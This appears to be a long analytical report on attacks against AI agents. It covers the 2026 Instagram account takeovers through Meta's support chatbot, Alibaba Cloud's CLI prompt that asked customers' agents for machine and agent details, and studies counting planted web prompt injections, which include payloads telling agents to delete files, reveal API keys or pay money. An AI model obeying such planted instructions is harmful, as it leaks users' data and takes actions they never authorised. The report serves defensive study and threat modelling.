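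In December 2025, Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* announced a test of an AI support assistant on Facebook. It also described changes to account recovery on both services, including better recognition of the devices and locations a person normally uses. Meta claimed that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the US and Canada had risen by more than 30 per cent that year, in relative terms. The assistant was still being tested, so it can't have contributed much to the rise.

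Meta launched the assistant in full on 19 March 2026. According to Meta (2026), it could answer questions about both services and take some actions on Facebook, such as resetting a password, with actions on Instagram to follow "in the future". But Meta had also begun offering it to people who couldn't log in to either service, in selected cases in the US and Canada.

Logged-out users are the hardest for a support agent to serve safely. A logged-in user has already given a password, so the software can restrict the agent to that user's account. A logged-out user hasn't yet proved who they are and can name any account. The agent must therefore be able to act on every account it might have to recover, much as the router company's help desk can open every customer's record.

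### From a chat to a new password

KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the site of the journalist Brian Krebs, describes a video of the method that pro-Iran hackers released on the messaging service Telegram. The attacker first used a VPN to make his connection appear to come from near the target's home town. He then started a password reset, chose to chat with the assistant and asked it to link the target's account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address.

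Paganini (2026) describes the remaining steps in *Instagram Account Hijacks Expose the Security Risks of AI-Powered Support*. The attacker typed the code into the chat, received an option to reset the password and chose a new one, all without needing the owner's mailbox. The attacker's own mailbox was visible in the video and open to the public, and the news site TechCrunch looked at it and confirmed that the code had arrived.

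404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* describes a video in which the hacker asks for the change in a few short, polite sentences that contain no trick. The only disguise was the VPN, which may have mattered because Meta treated a familiar location as a sign of the real owner. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* makes this connection by pointing to Meta's December announcement.

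Meta describes the process differently in *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general. The letter calls the tool High Touch Support and says that locked-out users could ask it to send a password reset link to their email address. If someone gave an address that didn't belong to the account, the system sent the link there anyway. The letter doesn't mention attaching a new address to the account. It may be summarising the process in the video, or there may have been two variants. In both versions, the attacker gives an address he controls and receives there what he needs to set a new password.

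### The accounts and the dates

The best-known victim was the Obama White House's Instagram account, unused since 2017, which posted pro-Iranian messages. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that Meta confirmed this hack but disputed that the hackers used this method. The hackers also defaced the account of John Bentivegna, the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force. Other reported victims include the cosmetics chain Sephora and Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta.

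Many of the thieves wanted the usernames, because short names from Instagram's early days sell for large sums. The hackers claimed to have taken several with a combined resale value of more than half a million dollars.

Meta's official total, published in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), is 20,225 people affected. In its letter to Nebraska, which lists 37 people there, Meta calls its count an upper bound, although some news reports said "at least" 20,225. Meta counted users who had no two-factor authentication, whose password the tool had reset and whose account an outsider had probably entered. Some may have been owners recovering their own accounts.

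Isaac and Tan (2026) report higher figures in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, citing internal Meta documents seen by The New York Times. According to the documents, the attack affected about 34,000 accounts. The attackers breached 20,000 of these and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. The breaches gave them access to email addresses, phone numbers and birth dates. According to Meta's letter, they could also have opened private messages, but Meta says it doesn't know what they looked at.

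Reports of how long the method worked range from weeks to months, partly because they count from different events.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Telegram users discuss the flaw, according to 404 Media |
| 19 March | Meta launches the assistant |
| 17 April | The breach begins, according to Meta's filing in Maine |
| 31 May | Instructions spread widely on Telegram, and Meta discovers the misuse |
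| 1 June | Meta says it has resolved the issue |
| 2 June | More users report losing their accounts, and Telegram users claim that the method still works |
| 5 June | Meta writes to Nebraska's attorney general |

From 17 April to 31 May is 44 days, a little over six weeks. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* says nearly seven weeks, which fits if the breach continued into early June. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from the newsletter this week in security, calls the abuse "months-long", which would be accurate only if the method discussed in March already worked. The text of Isaac and Tan's article says hackers discovered the bug in May, but a photo caption says March. Meta's filing is the best evidence for when the abuse began because the company has the password reset records, but it shows only the earliest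 misuse that Meta identified.

The end date is less certain. Meta said in its letter that it disabled the tool and cancelled outstanding reset links on the day it identified the misuse. The reports from 2 June might mean the fix was incomplete. They might also come from people who had lost their accounts earlier and only just noticed, or from sellers who wanted buyers to think the method still worked.

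Meta also made the owners of affected accounts prove their identity before they could log in again. It promised to fix the check before bringing the tool back and to review similar recovery processes. Its other support agents stayed in service. The internal documents that Isaac and Tan quote record a decision to pause only one experiment, "IG Forgot Password Chat". This is consistent with the letter if that experiment was the tool Meta disabled.

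### Proof of ownership

Before changing anything, Meta needed to establish that the person asking was entitled to control the account. The one-time code showed only that this person could read mail at the new address. That check can catch typing errors, but an attacker who gives his own address will always pass it.

The check that Meta says was missing is much better. If the software sends a reset link only to an address already on the account, a stranger can still request one, but it will go to the owner.

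This check can't help an owner who has lost access to the old mailbox, though, since a new address never matches the one on file. That person has to prove ownership another way, such as with the optional selfie video mentioned in Meta's December announcement. A familiar location is much weaker proof because a stranger can often find out where someone lives and use a VPN to appear to be there.

Meta attributes the failure to ordinary software rather than the model. According to its letter, the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and a bug in a separate code path let the unmatched address through. Its spokesman Andy Stone likewise told Isaac and Tan that some back-end checks had failed and that the AI agent wasn't the cause. On this account, the model passed on a request, as it was supposed to, and the other software should have rejected it. Many reports instead said that the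 chatbot failed to verify the owner, which suggests that the model made the decision.

Nobody outside Meta has published the code or the agent's instructions, so the claim has no independent confirmation. Meta also had a commercial reason to defend its agents, since it had introduced one for other businesses in the same month. But the claim fits the videos, in which the attackers asked once and the system sent the code. They didn't have to persist, invent an emergency or try different wordings, as attackers did in other cases.

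If Meta is right, the agent was a clear case of a confused deputy, because nothing behind it checked whose request it was carrying out. Dan Moore of the identity software company FusionAuth similarly argues in CPO Magazine's *Hackers Hijacked Instagram Accounts by Tricking Meta AI Support Chatbot* that companies concentrate on what an AI system might say and neglect whether it should be allowed to do what it is trying to do.

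### Conflicting reports about two-factor authentication

With two-factor authentication, a person logging in needs the password and a second proof, such as a code from the owner's phone. Someone who resets the password normally still needs the second proof, so two-factor authentication should have kept the attackers out. Reports conflict on whether it did.

The hackers behind the video said their method failed against every account that had two-factor authentication, according to Krebs. He concluded that even codes sent by text message, the weakest form Instagram offers, would probably have blocked it. Meta likewise wrote in its letter that an attacker could log in after a reset only if the owner hadn't turned on two-factor authentication.

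However, Engadget cites security researchers who said protected accounts were hijacked too, and CPO Magazine reports that some victims said the same. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* says the protection was "bypassed entirely". IBTimes UK's *The Chatbot Asked No Questions* notes the disagreement but does not resolve it.

Some of this may be confusion about the emailed code. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, writes that changing the email address allowed the hackers to complete two-factor authentication. The code in the video looks like a second factor, but the system sent it to the attacker's own address without involving the owner's phone.

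Owners may also have mistaken a password reset for a takeover. An owner with two-factor authentication could have found that their password no longer worked, even though the attacker never got in. Wong said her password had changed without her knowledge, she had received several reset attempts and the app had repeatedly logged her out. Those symptoms alone don't show whether anyone else got into her account.

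Two-factor authentication probably did stop most attempts, since the hackers' statement matches Meta's and they had no obvious reason to understate what their method could do. Meta's total excludes accounts with two-factor authentication by definition, so it can't show whether there were exceptions. That exclusion might also explain why the internal documents list about 14,000 more affected accounts than breached ones, but Isaac and Tan don't say how the two groups differ.

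### Whether this was an attack on AI

Security specialists disagreed about whether the incident was prompt injection. Willison (2026) wrote that it hardly qualified, and advised developers not to connect a support bot to anything that allows an account takeover in one step. Aiden Sinnott, a threat researcher at the security company Sophos, called it a form of prompt injection, according to bzh.life's *Хакери зламали Instagram-акаунт Білого дому часів Обами через ШІ-помічника Meta*, which relays a report in The Guardian.

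Willison's view fits the known facts better, because the attacker was the agent's user and Meta had built the agent to take requests from users. He had no authority over the account he named. Sinnott's description would be right if Meta had told the model to confirm ownership first and the attacker had got it to skip that step, but nothing published shows this happened.

A more general objection to treating the case as an AI attack is that Meta's faulty code would have been just as vulnerable behind an ordinary web form. Anyone could have entered someone else's username and their own email address, and received the reset link. Programmers have known for decades that password recovery needs a check on ownership, and they would have fixed the form without mentioning AI. The model's tendency to confuse instructions with data, which was essential to EchoLeak, played no visible part in this case.

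On the other hand, the agent may have been what exposed the flaw to outsiders. An ordinary reset page usually doesn't let people choose where the link goes, because the software looks up the address on file. In a chat, people can ask for anything, and a developer who wants the agent to help users who have lost access to their email has to let it pass on an address that the user supplies. Meta wrote in its letter that disabling the AI tool removed the faulty code path from production, which suggests that outsiders could reach the path only through the tool. It didn't say in the letter whether it had written that code for the agent or had already used it elsewhere.

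The method was also easy to pass on. The Next Web points out that stealing a valuable username used to require phishing, access to the owner's email or bribing a phone-company employee to move the owner's number to another SIM card. Here, a person who had watched a short video needed only a VPN and an email account. Plain language made the method easier to share, but a faulty web page would have been just as easy to demonstrate, and a malicious link like the one in Reprompt is even easier to share.

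It is also unclear how much of the damage came from the videos. By Meta's dates, people had been using the flaw for six weeks before the instructions spread widely, and Meta says it shut the tool down the same day. The 20,225 accounts average about 460 a day over 44 days, but Meta hasn't published a daily breakdown, so most of the takeovers could have come from a small group working quietly or from a rush in the last few days.

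Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* argues that automation made the mistake worse, because a support employee might approve one fraudulent request while the agent could approve them around the clock. That is true, but the web page with two boxes could also approve them around the clock.

If Meta's description of the bug is accurate, the evidence therefore favours the objection on the cause of the takeovers. The agent gave strangers a way to reach the bug, though the evidence for this is largely one phrase in Meta's letter. A better model would probably have helped less here than in any of the earlier cases. A more suspicious model might have refused some requests, but it would have had no reliable way to tell an owner with a new email address from a thief telling the same story.

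### Human support staff have made the same mistake

The Next Web says a human support agent would have verified the caller's identity. But Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs that chatbots are as eager to help as human support staff and as easy to trick.

A case from 2012 supports Goldin. The journalist Mat Honan described in Wired how hackers who wanted his three-letter Twitter name got into his accounts by phoning Amazon and Apple. In the first call to Amazon, they posed as Honan, gave his name, email address and billing address, and added a new credit card to his account. In a second call, they said they had lost access to the account and gave the new card's number as proof of identity. Amazon's staff then added a new email address to the account, and the hackers had a password reset sent to it.

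Amazon did ask for proof, but accepted a card number the caller had supplied himself. The one-time code in the Instagram chat had the same weakness, since it tested only the address the attacker had just provided.

The call to Apple went wrong in another way, because the employee had a check available and didn't enforce it. Honan's Amazon account showed the last four digits of his other cards, and Apple's support line accepted the last four digits of a card and his billing address as identification. The caller couldn't answer Honan's security questions, but the employee still issued a temporary password, which the hackers used to erase his phone, tablet and laptop. Apple said afterwards that its staff hadn't fully followed its own policies. The employee's decision to go ahead is closer to what Goldin means by persuasion than anything Meta has described.

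The telephone method took several calls per victim, and each call depended on what one employee would accept. On Instagram, the same short request worked on thousands of accounts. After Honan's article, Amazon stopped letting callers change email addresses and Apple suspended password resets by telephone, so customers who had really lost access had to find another way in. Some victims of the Instagram attack also had trouble regaining access in 2026. In a post that CPO Magazine quotes, one described spending six hours trying to reach a person while Meta's support AI sent four broken links.

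## Instructions planted for visiting agents

Meta's support agent took requests from strangers who wanted other people's accounts. In December 2026, a developer reported that a large company had itself sent instructions to an agent working for one of its customers.

The company was Alibaba Cloud, which rents out servers, storage and databases. Customers can manage these with its official command-line tool, a program that turns typed commands into requests to the company's servers. When an agent uses the tool, the server's reply goes into the model's context.

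According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the developer, who posts as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX, had been making ordinary queries for about an hour when calls to several services began to fail. Some calls returned 7,153 bytes of English text written for an AI agent. The sender called itself an "analysis proxy" and asked for the computer's login name, its public IP address and the email address attached to the user's code changes. It also asked for the project's code repository address and the agent's name, model, task, instructions, limits and available tools.

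The developer's queries needed none of this. The text from Alibaba Cloud included a direct request for the agent's model and instructions, whereas researchers who identified an agent's model from outside had to collect many replies and didn't recover its instructions.

### Where the text came from

The developer first had to rule out a tampered copy of the tool or a program on his Mac rewriting the traffic. He repeated the requests with a separate program that checked the server's certificate, the electronic credential that identifies a server's domain. The certificate was valid for the company's own domain, and his Mac had no added certificate that would have let another program pose as the server.

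IT之家's *官方 CLI 钓鱼提示词注入？* describes another test, using curl, a general-purpose program for sending web requests. The text came back only when the request carried the exact User-Agent of the official tool, version 3.3.4. A User-Agent is a line in which a program names itself and its version. When the developer changed the version number or the type of system in that line, the text disappeared. (IT之家 says he then got normal replies, while The Hacker News says he got ordinary errors.)

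These checks were sensible, but they covered only one person's machine, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the result. On 2 December, the company confirmed on the Chinese platform Weibo that it had sent the text, which removed most of the doubt.

It explained that frequent calls through an AI agent had triggered an anti-abuse rule, which blocked the requests and returned the prompt. It said the answers would help it tell malicious automation from ordinary use, and that it would use them only for security. It also said that in future it would take such countermeasures only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use, and would no longer send them as prompts.

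The company blamed a high rate of requests, but that doesn't fully fit the developer's tests, in which he got the text after a single request with the right User-Agent. The Hacker News suggests that the earlier hour of heavy use may have left some trace tied to his set-up, but nobody has confirmed this.

The developer sent none of the information. Nothing published shows that any other agent sent it either, and as of 4 December the company hadn't said whether it had received any. It was also unclear whether the company had finished the change it promised.

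### Whether a service should question agents this way

In the earlier cases of indirect injection, a stranger planted the text. Here it came from the service that the agent had called, over a connection with a valid certificate, which only shows who sent a response. The company gave a defensive reason for the text. Alibaba Cloud was entitled to refuse a request, slow it down or demand a fresh login, but it had no obvious right to direct a customer's agent to look up details on the customer's computer, so this was an attempt at prompt injection whatever its purpose.

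The company had a real problem, because a criminal with a stolen account can send the same commands as a customer's agent and may use the same official tool. The User-Agent is little help against a dishonest caller, who can write anything in it. Questioning the agent might work better, because an agent that obeys could reveal instructions that its operator would not have volunteered.

Many website owners publish a file called robots.txt that tells automated visitors which pages to leave alone, but Khodayari and colleagues point out that agents don't follow it consistently. If Alibaba Cloud's account is right, its prompt went only to callers whose requests the system had already blocked. Anyone who saw the prompt could ignore it, as the developer did.

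A customer may never see the prompt or get the chance to agree or refuse, because an agent reads the reply and goes on to its next step, often with nobody watching. The prompt also called for far more information than a check on abuse would seem to need. A repository's address and an agent's instructions can reveal what a company is working on, and an email address identifies the employee.

It seems a poor way to catch abusers, too. In the developer's test, a small change to the User-Agent avoided the prompt. Someone running an abusive script can easily make that change, while a customer who uses the official tool unmodified will keep sending the User-Agent that triggers the prompt. A script without a language model wouldn't answer, and a well-protected agent would refuse, so the company would learn most about customers whose agents were badly protected.

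If legitimate services routinely asked such questions, it would also harm everyone else, because developers would have to let their agents answer some of them and thieves could copy the format. The pages that worked best in Rahman and Kim's tests similarly presented a secret as a value the task required.

Alibaba Cloud promotes the tool in its documentation as suitable for agents, which can generate its commands and parse the results directly. The company can therefore hardly treat the use of an agent as suspicious in itself. A customer who used an agent as the documentation suggests had no reason to expect instructions in the results.

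Alibaba Cloud's *AI Mode* describes a more open way to recognise agents. From version 3.5.0, the tool can detect that it is running in a common agent environment and add a label to the User-Agent of each request, which the company says it uses for troubleshooting and statistics. Users can switch the label off or choose their own wording, so it won't expose anyone who wants to hide. But the company can still block or slow suspicious traffic without any details from the customer's computer, and I doubt the prompt would have added much.

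Alibaba had been on the other side of a similar dispute a few months earlier. 陈 (2026), in *列入“黑名单”，阿里为什么全面禁用Claude Code ？*, reports that it banned its staff from using Claude Code at work from 10 July. The cause, according to HK01's *中國工信部稱AI編程工具Claude模型存在安全後門隱患 危害嚴重*, was hidden code that a developer had found in the program. The code checked users who connected through a proxy for signs of a link to China, and reported the result to Anthropic through small punctuation changes in the system prompt. The head of Claude Code said it was an experiment to prevent unauthorised resale and distillation (training another model on Claude's output), and that the team would remove it. Ordinary code did the checking and reporting, so no model had to obey an instruction. But both companies collected, or tried to collect, information without asking the user, and both said they did so to prevent abuse.

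### Counting planted instructions on the web

Organisations other than Alibaba Cloud also write text for other people's agents. In their April 2026 study, Khodayari and colleagues confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions. About 3,000 were meant to identify AI bots, another 4,000 to protect a site's content from AI systems, and 1,500 to improve or damage someone's reputation.

To estimate how common such text is, the researchers searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive that publishes a new copy of a large part of the web roughly every month. That portion covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and found 27,860 matches.

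More than half of the matches were false alarms, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. The researchers checked the matches by hand, judging similar ones in groups, and kept those that worked as an instruction to a machine. That left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. The other 3,300 or so instructions came from the two search engines for internet-connected machines. The researchers had searched these engines for pages that already contained the phrases, so the results can't show how common the phrases are.

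Site operators wrote 81 per cent of the instructions in Common Crawl. People who supplied content such as job advertisements wrote 18 per cent, and visitors who left comments wrote 2 per cent. Over half of the operators' instructions were in HTTP headers, the technical lines that a server sends before the page itself. One change to a server's settings can put the same header on thousands of pages, so the number of hosts is a better guide to how many operators do this than the number of pages.

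Much of the text is more of a nuisance than a threat. The most common template, with 3,504 instances, is an instruction to return random numbers. Others are instructions to write a story or stop with an error. The motive is clearer in a few cases. One site has 541 copies of an instruction to treat its page as the only trustworthy source on a subject, and another has 1,262 copies of an instruction to send the agent's user to a different website.

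The researchers also report that 99 per cent of the instructions try to override the model's task directly. This figure is partly a result of how they searched, because many of the phrases they searched for were orders to ignore earlier instructions. Such a search would miss a page like Rahman and Kim's, where the request is disguised as part of the task.

It would also have missed Alibaba Cloud's text, which appeared only in reply to requests with a particular User-Agent that Common Crawl's software doesn't use. A crawl can miss text on any site that shows agents something different from what everyone else sees, and the archive doesn't include emails, support tickets or pages behind a login. The counts are a minimum for the pages that the researchers searched, and they provide almost no evidence about text aimed at a particular company's agent.

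### Google's 32 per cent

Google's researchers used the same archive to look for changes over time. @IT's *Googleが20億のWebを分析 AIを狙う「間接的プロンプトインジェクション」の実態* (2026) says each monthly edition held 2 to 3 billion pages, mostly from static English-language sites such as blogs and forums. The team searched for known patterns of prompt injection, then used Google's Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false matches, according to SecurityWeek. Google writes that most of what its early searches found was educational material about prompt injection.

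The genuine instructions ranged from pranks, such as telling an assistant to talk like a bird, to requests that an AI summary include useful context. Some site owners wanted assistants to recommend them over their competitors. Others tried to keep agents away, in one case by sending them to a page that never finishes loading.

Google classed two groups of instructions as malicious. Those in the first group were meant to make agents send out data such as passwords. They were few and crude, and the team found no significant number that used the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025. Those in the second group were meant to make agents destroy something, for example by deleting every file on the user's computer. Google thought such simple instructions were unlikely to succeed and that most of their authors were experimenting or joking.

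Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) quotes Google's best-known result, a relative increase of 32 per cent in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither Help Net Security nor @IT gives the underlying numbers, so this could be a rise from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. They also don't say whether Google adjusted for the size of each edition. An edition of 3 billion pages is 50 per cent larger than one of 2 billion, so an unadjusted count could rise by more than 32 per cent with no change in the web.

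Three months is a short time over which to judge a trend. If the 32 per cent rise continued at the same rate, the number would triple in a year, but a few enthusiastic pranksters could produce a rise like this and then lose interest. Infobae's *Google escaneó la web buscando trampas para los agentes de IA* (2026) concedes that three months don't make a historical series, but argues that the trend makes economic sense because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attacks are becoming cheaper. Google expects growth for the same reasons. The forecast is plausible, but the 32 per cent rise adds only a little support for it.

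The agreement between the two studies is also weaker evidence than it seems. Both searched the same archive for known patterns and found mostly simple text, so both would miss instructions that were not in the archive or did not match a known pattern.

### Examples with a clearer criminal purpose

The security company Forcepoint published ten examples of such instructions in the same week as Google's study. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes several of them. One tells the agent that the copyright owner forbids it to answer questions about the page, and another tells it to credit the content to a named consultant and recommend his services. Others are plainly hostile, telling the agent to reveal a secret API key (a password that programs use), delete files, or follow step-by-step directions to pay $5,000 through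 PayPal.

Mayur Sewani of Forcepoint takes the detail in the PayPal example as a sign that its author meant it for immediate use. He may well be right, but the detail doesn't show that any agent ever made the payment. Forcepoint also found the same templates on several domains and suspects that organised tools produced them, though neither it nor Google found evidence of a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Forcepoint picked these examples because they were interesting, so they show what people try but not how often.

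In July, Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments. In August, Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* examined 584,107 copies of llms.txt, a file in which a site provides information for AI systems, and found prompt injections in a few. So far, llms.txt doesn't seem to be a popular place to plant instructions, even though people write these files specifically for machines to read.

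### Planted, read and obeyed

These studies count planted text, not attacks on agents. A planted instruction can do harm only if an agent reads it and then obeys it, and how often agents read such instructions and how often they obey them are separate quantities.

When an agent visits a page, planted text reaches the model only if the agent's software includes it in the model's context. Software that passes on only the visible words will drop most hidden text. About 45 per cent of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl were in HTTP headers, and an agent whose software discards headers can't obey those.

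| Source | Planted | Read by agents in real use | Obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 12,075 instructions on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages | Not measured | Up to 8% in laboratory trials |
| Google | Malicious category up 32% in three months | Not measured | Not measured, though Google thought the simplest unlikely to succeed |
| Forcepoint | Ten selected examples | Not measured | Not measured |
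| Common Crawl | "A few" of 584,107 llms.txt files | Not measured | Not measured |
| Alibaba Cloud case | Confirmed by the company | At least one customer received the text | Unknown |

Researchers have therefore measured how common planted instructions are on part of the public web, and how often agents obey them only under controlled conditions. The middle column is nearly empty, and without that data nobody can work out how many agents planted text has misled.

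Suppose an agent opens pages at random from the 1.2 billion, its software passes everything on them to the model, and the model follows 8 per cent of planted instructions, the highest rate in the laboratory trials. The agent would then follow about one planted instruction per 1.5 million pages opened. At 1 per cent, it would follow about one per 12 million, and in many of those cases the result would be random numbers in a summary.

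But agents follow search results and links rather than opening pages at random, and someone who wants an agent to read a text will put it where agents go, as SNOOP did with its links. An attacker can also send the text in an email or a support ticket. The actual rate for a particular agent could be thousands of times higher than the calculated rate, or close to zero if the agent's software strips out most of the text.

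The laboratory figure is also weak evidence about whether an agent with a payment tool would send $5,000 to a stranger, because the models in those trials were summarising web pages.

A website's owner can see that an agent has visited but usually can't see what text entered its context. The companies that run agents can see that text, and they could search their logs for the phrases that Khodayari and colleagues looked for. That would give a lower limit on how often agents read planted text in real use.

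Alibaba Cloud is also unusually well placed to measure how often agents obey planted instructions. Its text arrived as the result of a call the agent had just made, so nearly every agent that received it would have read it. The company presumably knows how many copies it sent and how many answers came back to the address in the prompt. Dividing the number of answers by the number of copies would give a rough rate of obedience among agents doing real work, although some recipients may have been scripts or people typing commands.

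## How a threat model for an agent differs from one for ordinary software

Engineers normally write a threat model before any attack happens, to decide which safeguards to build. The real and demonstrated attacks on agents so far show which of the usual assumptions still hold.

| Case | Attacker's position | Entry point | Prior knowledge | Authority used | Outcome | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
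| ToolSiphon | Customer | Chat | Rough purpose of the tool | Agent's access to reference material | Most records copied in tests | Check the user's rights in the tool |
| SNOOP | Website owner | Menu of links | Pages the agent is likely to open | Agent's freedom to browse | User's question inferred in tests | Fetch pages in batches and choose locally |
| Disguised requests | Author of a web page | The page's text | A wording that works | Agent's access to a secret | Secret sent in tests | Permitted destinations, or a split agent |
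| EchoLeak | Anyone with the victim's address | Email | Copilot's search and filters | Employee's access | Leak demonstrated | Microsoft changed its servers |
| ServiceNow | User with few permissions | Ticket | How agents read tickets | Administrator's permissions | Another ticket copied | Settings left to customers |
| SalesBleed | Any web visitor | Contact form | A way past the address check | Agent's access to leads and accounts | Leak demonstrated | Address check repaired |
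| Instagram | Any web visitor | Support chat | Username and rough location | Agent's part in account recovery | Up to 20,225 accounts breached, by Meta's count | Tool disabled |
| Alibaba Cloud | Service the agent calls | Reply to a command | That an agent may be calling | Agent's access to the user's computer | Developer's agent sent nothing | Company promised to stop |

None of these attackers needed a stolen password or the product's source code. The Instagram thieves needed very little knowledge, but the EchoLeak researchers had to work out how Copilot's filters and the browser's list of approved addresses behaved, which mostly required knowledge of ordinary web software.

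The evidence for the cases in the table is uneven. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) grades evidence of attacks as A for controlled experiments, B for behaviour observed in real systems, C for confirmed compromises and D for speculation. The top three cases in the table are mostly grade A. The Copilot, ServiceNow and Salesforce demonstrations are roughly grade B, and only the Instagram case is clearly grade C.

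### Text as a way in, compared with SQL injection

In ordinary software, a stranger's text is dangerous only where code treats part of it as a command, and an engineer can search for those places. In an agent, any text in the context can affect the next tool call, so the threat model should list tickets, form fields, web pages and server replies as entry points.

The nearest older parallel to prompt injection is SQL injection, but David C argued in December 2025 that the comparison is dangerous. Many web security specialists assume the two problems are alike, so they may expect an equivalent of the parameterised query, which he thinks will probably never come. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on databases and few had protected them. Safer defaults came only after a decade of leaks. He fears a similar wave of breaches now that companies are adding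 LLMs to most of their applications.

In June, Willison (2025) argued that databases would never have been safe if parameterised queries had worked only 99 per cent of the time.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on the similarity between agents and ordinary software. It places prompt injection in the same family as buffer overflows and SQL injection, since in each case an attacker's data gets into a channel that also carries commands. Websites defeated SQL injection by changing how programs built queries, rather than by getting better at recognising malicious ones, and the paper draws the same lesson for agents. English has no grammar that would let a parser separate commands from data, so ordinary code outside the model has to enforce the separation by deciding which actions may go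 ahead.

David C disagrees with Narisetty and colleagues less than it seems. Both recommend safeguards outside the model, and both think the model can't enforce the separation itself. But an outside check covers less than a parameterised query does. It can stop the router company's agent from emailing a customer's record to a stranger, but it can't stop a planted passage from making the agent misreport what a ticket says, because misreporting involves no forbidden action to block.

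*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that current designs can't prevent every attack. It argues that a model that represents all text the same way can't reliably tell who wrote it, that outside text enters the computation that determines the model's behaviour, and that finite training can't cover every rephrasing of an attack. The result applies only to models without an enforced separation between instructions and data, so it doesn't rule out a new design or a check outside the model. A model that can't prevent every attack could still resist nearly all of them.

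The same preprint compares prompt injection to buffer overflows. David C counts these among the problems with a proper fix, and a programmer can correct any one overflow completely, but the industry took decades to contain the whole class with layered defences. That history seems a better guide than SQL injection to how progress on prompt injection might go.

The comparison with SQL injection is most misleading when it suggests that dangerous input can be filtered out. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, calculate that with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are about 10²⁵⁰ possible texts of 50 tokens, so no list of forbidden phrases can cover them. They also argue that working attacks are far from random and mostly combine a few techniques. In two public contests, only about 2 per cent of distinct submissions succeeded. A company can therefore test its agent against each known technique,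 even though it can't block every wording.

### Valid permissions, insiders and intruders who bring no tools

An attack on ordinary software usually gives the attacker rights he didn't have. In most of the cases in the table, the attacker gained no rights, and the agent used its own rights or its user's on his behalf.

Insider misuse is similar in this respect. An employee who looks up an ex-partner's address in the customer database uses a valid login and makes an ordinary query. Employers limit this by giving people access only to what their job requires and by ensuring that no one can complete a risky transaction alone. Both measures make sense for agents, though the ServiceNow case shows that dividing powers between two agents achieves little if one can call on the other without anyone's approval.

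Employers also rely on background checks and the threat of dismissal. Neither has an equivalent for an agent, which has no grudge or debts to discover. The person with the motive is outside the company, perhaps in another country, and may never have logged in to any of its systems.

Attacks on agents also resemble what security staff call living off the land. An intruder who has broken into a network uses the administrative tools already there instead of installing malicious software, so a virus scanner finds nothing. Attacks on agents are similarly hard to detect because the log shows only tools that the company installed.

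An attacker targeting ordinary software has to break in and then know which commands to type. Someone who can write to an agent doesn't have to break in and can let the model work out the commands. In the OMNI-LEAK tests, an attacker who didn't know the database's layout still got GPT-4.1 to email out the private numbers, about half as often as an attacker who knew it.

### Success as a probability, compared with social engineering

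Ordinary exploits can fail on the first attempt. SearchLeak depended partly on a race between two events, and some memory attacks depend on guessing an address. But engineers can often calculate those odds from the design. The success rate of an injected text, by contrast, depends on its wording, as Rahman and Kim's rewritten pages showed.

Attacks on agents resemble social engineering, in which someone talks an employee into breaking a rule, because the attacker can't be sure in advance what will work. A fraudster's story can fail with one clerk and work with the next. Some methods also carry over, such as inventing an emergency or asking for a whole email rather than the secret it contains.

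Unlike a fraudster who targets a human clerk, an attacker who targets an agent may be able to practise on a copy. Companies that buy the same product may have agents built on the same model, so he can rehearse on his own account. The result is less certain if the target company's agent has different instructions or tools.

A threat model for an agent therefore needs a success rate for each path, along with the number of attempts and the kind of attack that produced it. A rating of "unlikely" means little without those details. Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate rose with repeated attempts, and Narisetty and colleagues conclude from this that such a defence reduces incidents without setting a limit on them.

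The rate can also change when the vendor updates the model. Developers of ordinary software know which lines they changed and can direct their tests there, though an update can still break something unexpectedly. Retraining can alter a model's response to almost any text. Damianakis and Psounis cite earlier work in which a model's weaknesses depended more on its family and training than on its general ability, so a more capable replacement isn't necessarily safer.

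A company should repeat its tests of an agent when the underlying model changes, because the results for one model may not hold for another. Rahman and Kim's pages produced very different results on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5.5 were mixed. No known breach in these cases began with a model update.

### Severity scores and patches

Software vendors normally respond to a flaw by scoring its severity and releasing a corrected version. Both steps are better suited to the web weaknesses in EchoLeak than to the problem of Copilot following the email's instructions.

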